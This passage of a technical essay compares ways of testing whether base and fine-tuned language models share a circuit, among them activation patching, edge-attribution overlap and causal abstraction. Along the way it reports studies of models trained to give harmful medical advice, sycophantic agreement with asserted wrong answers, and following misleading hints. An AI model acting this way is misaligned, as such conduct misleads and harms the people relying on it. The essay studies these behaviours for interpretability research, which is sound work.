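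However, the paper doesn't specify which token positions the patch covered. If it covered all of them, patching the last layer should have given the base model roughly the tuned model's margin between the two answers. A small effect there would mean that the two models' margins were already similar, so patching layer 8 had no gap to close and the peak there came from mixing two models. If the patch covered a single position, such as the end of the prompt, a late patch could change little beyond the first token of the answer, and the effect would fade with depth because of how the experiment was set up. Replacing the activations with random noise also had almost no effect, which is easier to explain if the patch covered few positions. In either case, the evidence for a bottleneck is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

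Chaudhury also found that four principal components of the tuned activations reproduced the effect of the full patch (161.6 against 160.3 on the preference measure). Chaudhury writes that these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the reduced patch was nearly the same as the full one, so its success is weak evidence that the change is low-dimensional.

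### The answer can travel with the patch

Late sites cause trouble even when the patch covers a single head. Leaving aside normalisation and any later layers, replacing a head's output changes the receiver's scores for the next token by

$$W_U\,(a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{receiver}})$$

where $a$ is the head's output and $W_U$ the output matrix. How the donor arrived at $a_{\text{donor}}$ doesn't enter into it. One could replace all of the donor's earlier layers with a lookup table that supplies the right vector, and the receiver would improve by the same amount. Because the prompt is the same, a late component may already hold the donor's answer, as the Value Fetchers did.

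*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value of a transplant and this limit. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. The base model got 36.3% right. Llama represents the numbers in these questions partly on circles. In certain planes of the residual stream, called Fourier planes, a number's position goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. Training a LoRA on the right answers raised accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles more regular. A second LoRA, trained only to make the circles more regular, reached 73.3%.

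Todd and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning produces better answers by improving the circles. From the trained models' activations at the last token after layer 18, they moved only the coordinates in the Fourier planes for the starting month and the gap into the base model. They then did the same with the directions in which the trained and base activations differ most.

| What moved into the base model | Donor | Accuracy | Share of donor's accuracy | Transfer fraction |
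|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 36.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 64 random directions | either | 37.2% | 51% | 0.02 |
| Fourier planes | trained on circles | 37.3% | 51% | 0.03 |
| Top 16 difference directions | trained on answers | 65.5% | 91% | 0.82 |
| Top 16 difference directions | trained on circles | 68.9% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Top 64 difference directions | trained on circles | 73.0% | 99.6% | 0.99 |

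The paper describes the 16-direction patches as recovering 91–94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. This figure is a share of the donor's accuracy, and applying no patch would already score 50%. Measured from that baseline, the transfer fractions are 0.82 and 0.88. These are still high, but the difference between the two measures would matter a great deal for a weaker patch.

The Fourier result is strong evidence for the transplant view. Training did produce the regular circles, and a study that only compared representations would probably have credited them with the improvement. But moving them into the base model helped no more than moving random directions. The same thing happened on a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, for which Llama represents the character count as a position on a helix. Moving the trained models' helix coordinates into the base model cut its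 average error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9, while the trained models' own errors were 4.6 and 7.3.

The success of the difference directions is harder to interpret. Each LoRA changed only one MLP, in layer 3 or layer 4, so all later layers are identical in donor and receiver, and moving the whole residual stream at layer 18 was certain to work. The experiment does show that moving the last token's activations is enough, and that a few dozen directions hold nearly all the relevant information. It doesn't test whether training preserved the circuit in the later layers, because those layers weren't trained.

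Todd and colleagues also tested what information the 16 directions carry. They replaced the donor's values for each prompt with the average over all prompts with the same sum, meaning the starting month's number plus the gap. Accuracy was 60.5% for the circle-trained donor and 62.9% for the answer-trained one. Averages over prompts with the same gap gave only 22.2% and 38.5%. So the patch mainly delivers the result of the addition rather than the numbers being added. Prompts with the same sum also have the same answer, so this comparison can't rule out that the patch delivers the month itself. In either case, the base model receives the result of a calculation the donor has already done.

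### Moving the site earlier

One response is to patch at early tokens, before the model can have computed the answer. The negated statements in OLMo 2 are the best example. Patching in the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement tokens raised the base model from 0.34 to 2.59. The base model still had to carry the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into "True" or "False", using its own weights in 20 of the 32 layers, so those layers could evidently do this before any fine-tuning.

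Patching at different layers shows the information moving from the statement to later parts of the prompt. The states at the statement transferred 22% of the improvement at layer 10, 82% at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. The states after the statement, at the answer instruction and the cue "Answer:", transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16.

In this prompt the question came before the statement, so the model could have worked out the answer while reading the statement. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment with the statement first. The hidden states from the statement still transferred 75% at layer 12, before the model had seen any question. Supervised fine-tuning had apparently changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the better encoding.

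Apertus improved on the same task in a different way. Its states within the statement never transferred more than 23%, while the states after it transferred 96% by layer 10. A behavioural comparison would show that both base models misjudge negation and neither fine-tuned model does. The transplants show that the improvement arises in different places in the two models, and they do so without requiring anyone to specify what the model computes there.

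In the main experiments, Laubrock asked models whether a German text was by a human or an AI, a judgement that further training made worse. On 238 textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 2's $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50. Laubrock swapped states between the two checkpoints at 12 depths. Swapping the states at the text itself did not transfer the difference at any depth, in either direction. Swapping the states after the text did so from layer 12 onwards, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's score of −0.50. Before layer 12 the difference was spread out, and the instruction before the text carried 34–48% of it at layers 6 to 10.

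The evidence leaves open whether training changed how the model processes the text or only how the question uses it. By layer 12, the states after the text contain information collected from the text in all the layers below, and the patch moves all of it. In Laubrock's words, such a patch shows where the difference sits, "not which computation produced it". Replacing the text states at layer 12 also can't change the information that the question states took from the receiver's own text in earlier layers. Laubrock suggests replacing the text states in every layer up to a given depth at once, which would separate the two explanations, but did not run that experiment. In Apertus, the text states in the lower layers did carry part of the difference, 22–46% when they were patched into the base model.

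### Hybrids that resemble neither parent

A patched model is a combination that no one trained, and it can behave in ways that neither original model does. On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after fine-tuning. When Laubrock took the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the text and put them into the base model at layer 12, the base model scored −0.48. The transfer fraction was 1.94, meaning the score moved nearly twice the distance between the two original scores. Joining the fine-tuned model's first layer to the base model's remaining layers gave 0.73, better than either original model. That transfer fraction was −0.64, because the score moved away from the fine-tuned model's.

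On the authorship task, six of the 18 stitched versions of Apertus scored reliably outside the range between the base and fine-tuned models' scores, as did four of the 18 stitched versions of OLMo 2. To test whether stitching disturbs models in general, Laubrock repeated the procedure with factual statements, which the base and fine-tuned models judge about equally well. Only one of 28 stitched models scored reliably outside the range. But the factual scores were well above chance, while the authorship scores were close to chance, where a slight disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control would be a task where scores are also near chance but didn't change with training, and Laubrock acknowledges that this is missing.

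These results also make intermediate fractions harder to trust. A fraction of 1.94 can't be a share of anything. But if the mixture itself can move the score that far, it could also make a true share of 0.2 look like 0.6, and the error would be undetectable from the number alone. The shares for different token positions needn't add up to 1 either. In OLMo 2, the states at the statement tokens transferred 82%, and the states after them transferred 37% at the same layer.

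Choosing the site by its effect adds another difficulty. An exploratory experiment from 2026 used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a LoRA version trained to give bad medical advice. It searched 1,008 units (784 heads and 224 slices of MLPs), pasting them from the original model into the fine-tuned one, and kept adding those that favoured safe answers. It ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. On 36 new questions, a language-model judge rated 27 of the patched model's answers safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the original, a transfer fraction of 0.89. On the multiple-choice questions used in the search, random sets of 17 units raised the margin for the safe answer by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads.

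So a small set of heads was enough to undo most of the harm, but it is less clear that these heads are the mechanism. The same patch raised the margin for the right answer on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for random units, which suggests that some of its effect was not specific to medicine. The experiment also added a single direction to the original model, the average difference between the two models' activations, but did not paste in the fine-tuned heads. On the multiple-choice measure, adding this direction almost installed the bad behaviour, lowering the original model's margin for safe answers from +25.1 logits to −0.2. When it wrote out its answers, though, the model still gave 9 safe answers out of 15, compared with 14 before and 12 with a random direction of the same size. These counts are rough because they come from only 15 questions and one training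 run, but they show that a patch can look like a full transfer on one measure and a weak one on another.

### What a failed transplant leaves open

A patch that has no effect is usually less informative than one that works, because the failure can have several causes. The patched site may carry nothing relevant, or it may carry information that has an effect only in combination with activations at another site, as seems to be the case for the statement states in Gemma 3 4B. The receiving model may also be unable to use the information, as with the rotated stream in the invented model.

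Record extraction was one of the skills that didn't carry over in Loos and Eberle's experiments. The base model still got no records right when they raised the learning rate to $10^{-4}$. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers trained keys and values specifically to improve a frozen model, and these matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The failed transfers therefore reflect what ordinary fine-tuning put in the keys and values, rather than a limit on what keys and values can carry. The fine-tuned models could mostly still extract records with the base model's keys and values for the prompt, so the skill depends on the trained weights during generation. Those weights may implement a new circuit or a strengthened old one.

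## The view that a shared circuit means the same components and connections

On this view, two checkpoints share a circuit if the same heads and MLPs matter in both and the same edges connect them. Researchers can test this by searching for the circuit in each checkpoint separately and comparing the results, instead of moving activations between checkpoints.

Each model runs on its own weights and activations, which avoids the problems of hybrid models and of patched activations that carry the answer with them. Researchers don't have to choose a site, because the search can score every edge in the model, including those on routes nobody suspected. Someone who steers a base model by scaling five of its heads can also use the result to check whether the same five heads matter after further training.

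### Scoring every edge

The obvious way to score an edge is to patch it and measure the effect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and each would need its own run on every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method that Syed and colleagues tested, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

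$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Their difference is the change that a patch would make to the input of $v$. $L$ is a loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed, and its gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of that input. The dot product of the two vectors estimates the change in loss. If the patch would change the input by $(-2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-0.5, 0.1)$, the score is $1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1$, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.1.

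The method is fast because one backward pass gives the gradient for every $v$. Rotating both vectors together does not change the score. The hypothetical model with the rotated stream, where a transplant failed, would therefore get exactly the same scores as its base model.

The estimate can be poor because it assumes the loss keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even where a full patch would matter. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP scores and the measured effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$).

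Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with flat gradients. It averages the gradient over $m$ inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient is taken at a fraction $k/m$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. With $m = 1$, the gradient is taken only at the clean prompt, which is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$, which takes about five times as much computation.

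Researchers build a circuit from the edges whose scores have the largest absolute values, so it can include edges that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on most of them. On subject–verb agreement, EAP missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, and its circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges preserved none of the behaviour.

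EAP-IG can also fail to find a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared it with ACDC, a slower search that patches edges one by one and drops those with little effect. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. There is little point in comparing circuits across checkpoints if they don't work in their own models.

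### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure for two circuits $A$ and $B$ is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two checkpoints' lists of their ten highest-scoring heads have eight heads in common, the lists contain 12 different heads in all, so their Jaccard overlap is $J = 8/12 = 0.67$. This is lower than the 80% that most people would give if asked how much the lists share. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of each list is shared.

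Jaccard overlap, $J$, is harder to interpret when the lists differ in length. If a circuit of 72 heads lies wholly inside one of 175, then $J = 72/175 = 0.41$, even though training has removed none of the 72. Containment, $|A \cap B| / |A|$, is the share of the first circuit that is also in the second, and here it is 1. But containment can overstate similarity, since a circuit that includes the whole model contains every other circuit. In the entity-tracking study, Goat's 175 heads included 54 of Llama's 72, which gives a containment of 0.75 and a Jaccard overlap of 54/193, or 0.28. The same result can therefore look like a mostly preserved circuit or a mostly new one.

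Rank correlations need no cut-off because they compare the order of all the heads or edges. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. Both run from −1 to 1. But most edges hardly matter to the task, so a high correlation may mainly reflect agreement about unimportant edges.

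Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the share of entries that the two lists have in common at each depth $d$ and averages these shares with falling weights:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

$A_{1:d}$ is the top $d$ entries of the first list. With the common choice of $p = 0.9$, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight.

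All of these need a baseline. The standard one is the hypergeometric test, which treats one circuit as a random draw from the model's $N$ components. If the circuits have $n$ and $K$ components, the probability of sharing exactly $k$ by chance is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

and adding this up for $k$ and every larger number gives the probability of an overlap at least as large. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.15 heads on average. The probability of sharing eight or more is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$.

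### Knowledge conflicts in three model pairs

In the most thorough recent comparison of this kind, *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contradict facts the models had learned, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can continue with "basketball", following the prompt, or with "soccer", following the fact it learned. Earlier work had traced this choice to a few late attention heads, some favouring the prompt (context heads) and others the stored fact (memory heads).

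They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 764 prompts, or 870 for Gemma. The tuned models followed the false sentence far less often than the base models. They tested whether tuning had "rewired" the circuit, so that it used new heads, or "gated" it, so that the same heads had more or less influence.

Pandere and colleagues set their thresholds in advance, counting an overlap above 0.6 as preserved and one below 0.3 as rewired. They use only heads to distinguish gating from rewiring. Edges are used only to determine the type of gating, so a circuit with the same heads and entirely new connections would still count as gated. This requirement is weaker than the view's name suggests, which matters because a 2025 arithmetic study had reported stable nodes with changed edges.

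For heads they used a gradient-based score similar to EAP's, and for edges EAP-IG.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the false sentence, base | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Follows the false sentence, tuned | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Jaccard, top 10 context heads | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Jaccard, top 10 memory heads | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Mean of the two | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
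| Jaccard, top 10 edges | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard, top 50 edges | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Jaccard, top 100 edges | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Jaccard, top 1,000 edges | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The mean head overlap is at least 0.60 in all three pairs, and Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates the circuit. The evidence for this is strong for Gemma and fairly strong for Llama. Qwen only just reaches the threshold, and its memory heads alone fall below it, with seven of ten shared. Qwen would have been in the middle band if either list had one fewer shared head.

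Whether the edges count as preserved depends on the cut-off. All three pairs qualify at the top ten edges, only Llama at the top 50, and none at the top thousand. Pandere and colleagues had chosen 50 as the cut-off beforehand. No pair falls below 0.3 at any of these cut-offs, so the data don't support rewiring, but "preserved" describes the heads better than the edges. RBO, which gives more weight to the top of the list, is 0.83 for the edges in Llama and Gemma and 0.53 in Qwen.

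Gradient scores are only estimates, so Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the heads. In each of the six models they took the five strongest context heads and the five strongest memory heads, and amplified them, replaced their outputs with averages or set them to zero. They had predicted whether each intervention would make the model follow the prompt more or less often, and all 36 predictions were right. (The odds of one in $2^{36}$ that the paper gives for this are too generous, because averaging out five heads and zeroing the same five are nearly the same test.)

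Removing the context heads lowered the rate of following the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. But the tuned models started from much lower rates. As a share of the starting rate, the drops were 46–95% in the base models and 38–92% in the tuned ones, which fits the claim that similar heads are still responsible for following the prompt. The control was to remove ten random sets of five heads from the same upper half of each model, and the average change was between −3 and +2 points. The chosen context heads had a larger effect than any random set in all six models, and the memory heads did in four.

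These experiments confirm that the heads on each list matter in the model they came from. Removing the base model's five heads from the tuned model would test sharing more directly. Pandere and colleagues expect steering and pruning methods developed on base models to carry over to tuned ones, but they leave cross-model patching to future work.

All the models also received plain text without a chat template, which isn't how people normally use the tuned ones. The format can change the behaviour that a comparison is meant to explain. When Gupta and colleagues tested base and aligned models in chat format, alignment seemed to make four of six models more likely to follow a misleading hint. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

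### Why beating chance is a weak bar

Every overlap in the study of knowledge conflicts is far higher than random lists would give. That rules out very little, because two circuits in similar models can overlap for reasons unrelated to the task. Some components, such as the first MLP in GPT-2 small, matter for almost anything a model does.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six different tasks within single models, keeping the top 10% of components. With EAP-IG in the Gemma-2 models, the circuits for any two tasks had a Jaccard overlap between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. All of these pairs would count as preserved by the thresholds in *Rewired or Gated?*. A base model and its fine-tune could therefore pass a component-level test just because both have the same general-purpose components. Circuits made of individual neurons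 distinguished the tasks better, with an average overlap across tasks that never exceeded 0.12.

Edges are also more specific than nodes. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small shared at least a quarter of their nodes by Jaccard overlap, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 of their edges. However, edge overlap can be low even when the model has not changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of a task and searched the same model for a circuit each time. The top 5% of edges had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.30 and 0.66. The overlap between the untuned and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 0.39 to 0.61 for the top 50 edges, falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the tasks and cut-offs differ, but it suggests that tuning need not change the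 edges any more than rewording a prompt does.

Larger circuits share more components by chance. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured how much of its original circuit remained. After reinforcement learning, the new circuit contained 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest this helps explain why reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's other abilities.

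The circuits are so large that much of their overlap could occur by chance. The original circuit has 297 of the model's 576 heads, the one after reinforcement learning has about 296, and the one after supervised fine-tuning has about 265. A random set of 296 heads would contain 51% of the original circuit, and a random set of 265 would contain 46%. The overlap is 17 points above chance after reinforcement learning but only six points above chance after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the methods remains after this correction, but "half the circuit was preserved" would be a misleading summary of the supervised result. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also describe the reinforcement-learning model as a continuation of the supervised one. If so, either some of the lost heads came back or the search missed them in the supervised model.

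A high overlap can come from how a program breaks ties between equal scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied small transformers that predict the next step in a logic proof. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models' top ten heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, but many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by head number in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, about the same as the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random in proportion to their scores. They recommend that every study report its tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the overlap.

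### Running one checkpoint's circuit in the other

A researcher can do better than counting shared parts by finding a circuit in one checkpoint, keeping the same edges in the other, ablating the rest and measuring faithfulness. The second model still uses its own weights and activations, so this test keeps the approach's main advantage over transplants.

Hanna and colleagues argued for such tests using different tasks in one model. For the name task, an EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0% even though it contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. In another experiment, they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and for naming a thing's category (as in "diamonds, and other gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on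 categories, so a single overlap figure can't predict both results.

Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness were closely correlated (0.86). Most of that correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed. At intermediate overlap, where most comparisons of base and tuned models fall, the result depends on which parts the circuits share. Containment distinguishes the two directions of a comparison, but Hanna and colleagues found that it overestimated the similarity of several pairs.

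Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman applied the test to base and instruction-tuned models in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026). They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a prompt to pull an estimate towards it. The models read a low or high number in a sentence about a slot machine, then chose among nine answers to a question such as how many days something takes. Owusu and colleagues measured the right answer's score minus the score of the answer matching the irrelevant number, and ranked edges by EAP-IG.

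When each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges, the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B shared 64–66% of these edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66–71%. By this measure, tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one. The next table shows how faithful each model's circuit was with its own top edges and with the other version's.

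| Model being run | Low number, own edges | Low number, sibling's edges | High number, own edges | High number, sibling's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The overlap is nearly the same in every case, yet faithfulness with the sibling's edges ranges from 0.17 to 1.86. A value above 1 means the circuit overshoots the full model, so 1.86 isn't a success either. The same number of random edges recovers essentially nothing, so the siblings do have something in common. The circuits mostly carry over for high numbers but often don't for low numbers.

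Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which edges matter most, but the low-number results may be due as much to unreliable rankings. On low-number prompts in the base Qwen model, the tuned model's low-number edges scored only 0.29, while the tuned model's high-number edges scored 0.78. The tuned Llama model's own low-number edges scored 0.41, and its own high-number edges scored 0.81. If a model's own ranking can miss a circuit that works twice as well, a low score with the other model's ranking is weak evidence that the circuit has changed.

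Failure in small circuits also barely lowers a score averaged over circuits of all sizes, because circuits larger than 5% of the graph account for 95% of the average. On this measure, the siblings' edges score between 0.90 and 0.99, almost as high as the models' own. Random edges score at least 0.25, the score interpolation gives to a set of edges that recovers nothing until more than half the graph is included.

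Low overlap can mislead in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. The circuits looked specialised for their own kind of word, but they worked about equally well on the other kinds. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test can also detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to follow two different rules, ablations had already shown separate groups of components, and both the edges and the transfer results differed. Low overlap between two checkpoints can therefore count as evidence of a new mechanism only after repeated searches and a transfer test.

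The same approach works with heads. Gupta and colleagues found eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it follow misleading hints. They separately fine-tuned the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints, and it began to follow misleading hints too. Resetting the same eight heads to the values they take without the hint reversed 54–73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The two tuned models have only the base model in common, so these heads were probably suited to this role before either model was tuned.

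### The same heads at different strengths

Even if two lists of heads matched perfectly, they would not show how much each head contributes. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, measured each head's contribution in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt asserts a wrong answer. They patched each head from the run without the assertion into the run with it, and found a group of early heads that carry the stated opinion. In a second comparison, they swapped the answer labels and included no opinion, and found later heads that retrieve the answer.

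| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of effects across all heads in the group | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned effect against base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Mean effect of the tuned model's top ten, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Mean effect of the same heads, in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

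Tuning left the answer heads almost unchanged and roughly doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. The opinion heads as a group became more influential, which is a larger change than the replacement of three heads that the overlap figures suggest. The doubling is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten heads for their strength in the tuned model, and some will have looked strong partly by luck. The slope of 1.33 doesn't depend on that choice, because it uses all the early heads. The prompts also differed in format, since only the tuned model has a chat template, but the wording of the opinion was the same.

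A comparison that accounted for strength would describe this result better than any overlap between sets. Hanna and colleagues suggest one such comparison, a distance between graphs that weights each edge by its score. For others to use it, researchers would have to publish the scores as well as the circuits.

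## The view that a shared circuit means the same algorithm

Scores for heads and edges measure how much each part contributes to an answer, but not what it computes. Some researchers hold that two checkpoints share a mechanism if the same intermediate variables, such as "the city this landmark is in", determine the answer in both, even if different heads carry those variables or the activations encode them differently.

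The best argument for this view is that knowing a model's variables helps predict its behaviour on new inputs. In the invented landmark example, someone who knew that one fine-tuned version used the local language instead of the city as its intermediate variable could have predicted its mistake about Rio de Janeiro. Knowing only its heads and edges would not have been enough. The version with the rotated residual stream behaves like the base model on every prompt. Calling it a new mechanism would be like calling a program new because it stores its variables at different memory addresses.

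The theory behind this view is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where enormous numbers of small variables interact. The theory supports the verdict on the rotated model because an algorithm that summarises a network also summarises any reversible re-encoding of it (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). The same paper points out that even a perfect match under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is.

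### Swapping a carry

A high-level causal model is an algorithm written as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. For two-digit numbers with digits $a_1a_0$ and $b_1b_0$ and a sum below 100, the method taught in school is

$$s = a_0 + b_0, \qquad c = \lfloor s/10 \rfloor, \qquad \text{units} = s \bmod 10, \qquad \text{tens} = a_1 + b_1 + c$$

where $c$ is the carry. A network could give the same answers without a carry, for example by remembering the sums of common pairs. An alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from the activations there.

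An interchange intervention runs one problem, the base, with a variable set to the value it takes on another problem, the source. Suppose the base is 27 + 35 = 62, where the carry $c$ is 1, and the source is 21 + 34 = 55, where $c$ is 0. With the source's carry, the algorithm still gets 2 for the units but gets 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 for the tens, so it predicts 52. The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by saving the activations aligned with $c$ on 21 + 34 and pasting them into the run on 27 + 35.

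The network passes this test if it answers 52. An answer of 62 would mean that the patch had no effect, and 55 would suggest that the patched activations contained the source's whole answer. Because 52 is the answer to neither problem, the network can't produce it by copying an answer. This avoids the main weakness of patching at late sites, where the patched activations can include the source's finished answer.

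Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs $(b, s)$ on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}_{\text{swap from } s}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{\text{swap from } s}(b)\big]$$

A high score has to be compared with a baseline. If half of all problems have a carry, a randomly chosen base problem and source problem have the same carry half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. A swap that does nothing would therefore score 50% in a network that always adds correctly.

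### Variables spread over many neurons

Early studies looked for each variable in its own group of neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and checks whether the total exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should give "true". Replacing the value of the first hidden neuron instead gives a total of 1.54 and the answer "false". The swap works if the rotation is undone first, because each coordinate then holds exactly one input.

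Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the network's activations on the base and the source, it replaces the base activation with

$$h_b \leftarrow R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Here $R$ is a rotation matrix, and $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to be swapped and zeros elsewhere. The formula rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

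Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. DAS found variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment with groups of individual neurons reached 73%. IIA was near chance when they looked for a variable holding the identity of the first object.

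Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a further rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. Two checkpoints could therefore both get a perfect score for "the relation" when only one had computed it by that layer.

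### Fitting one algorithm to both checkpoints

One way to compare two checkpoints is to fit the same candidate algorithms to each separately and see which succeed. Prakash and colleagues did a coarser version of this with desiderata-based masks, which select whole heads instead of rotated directions.

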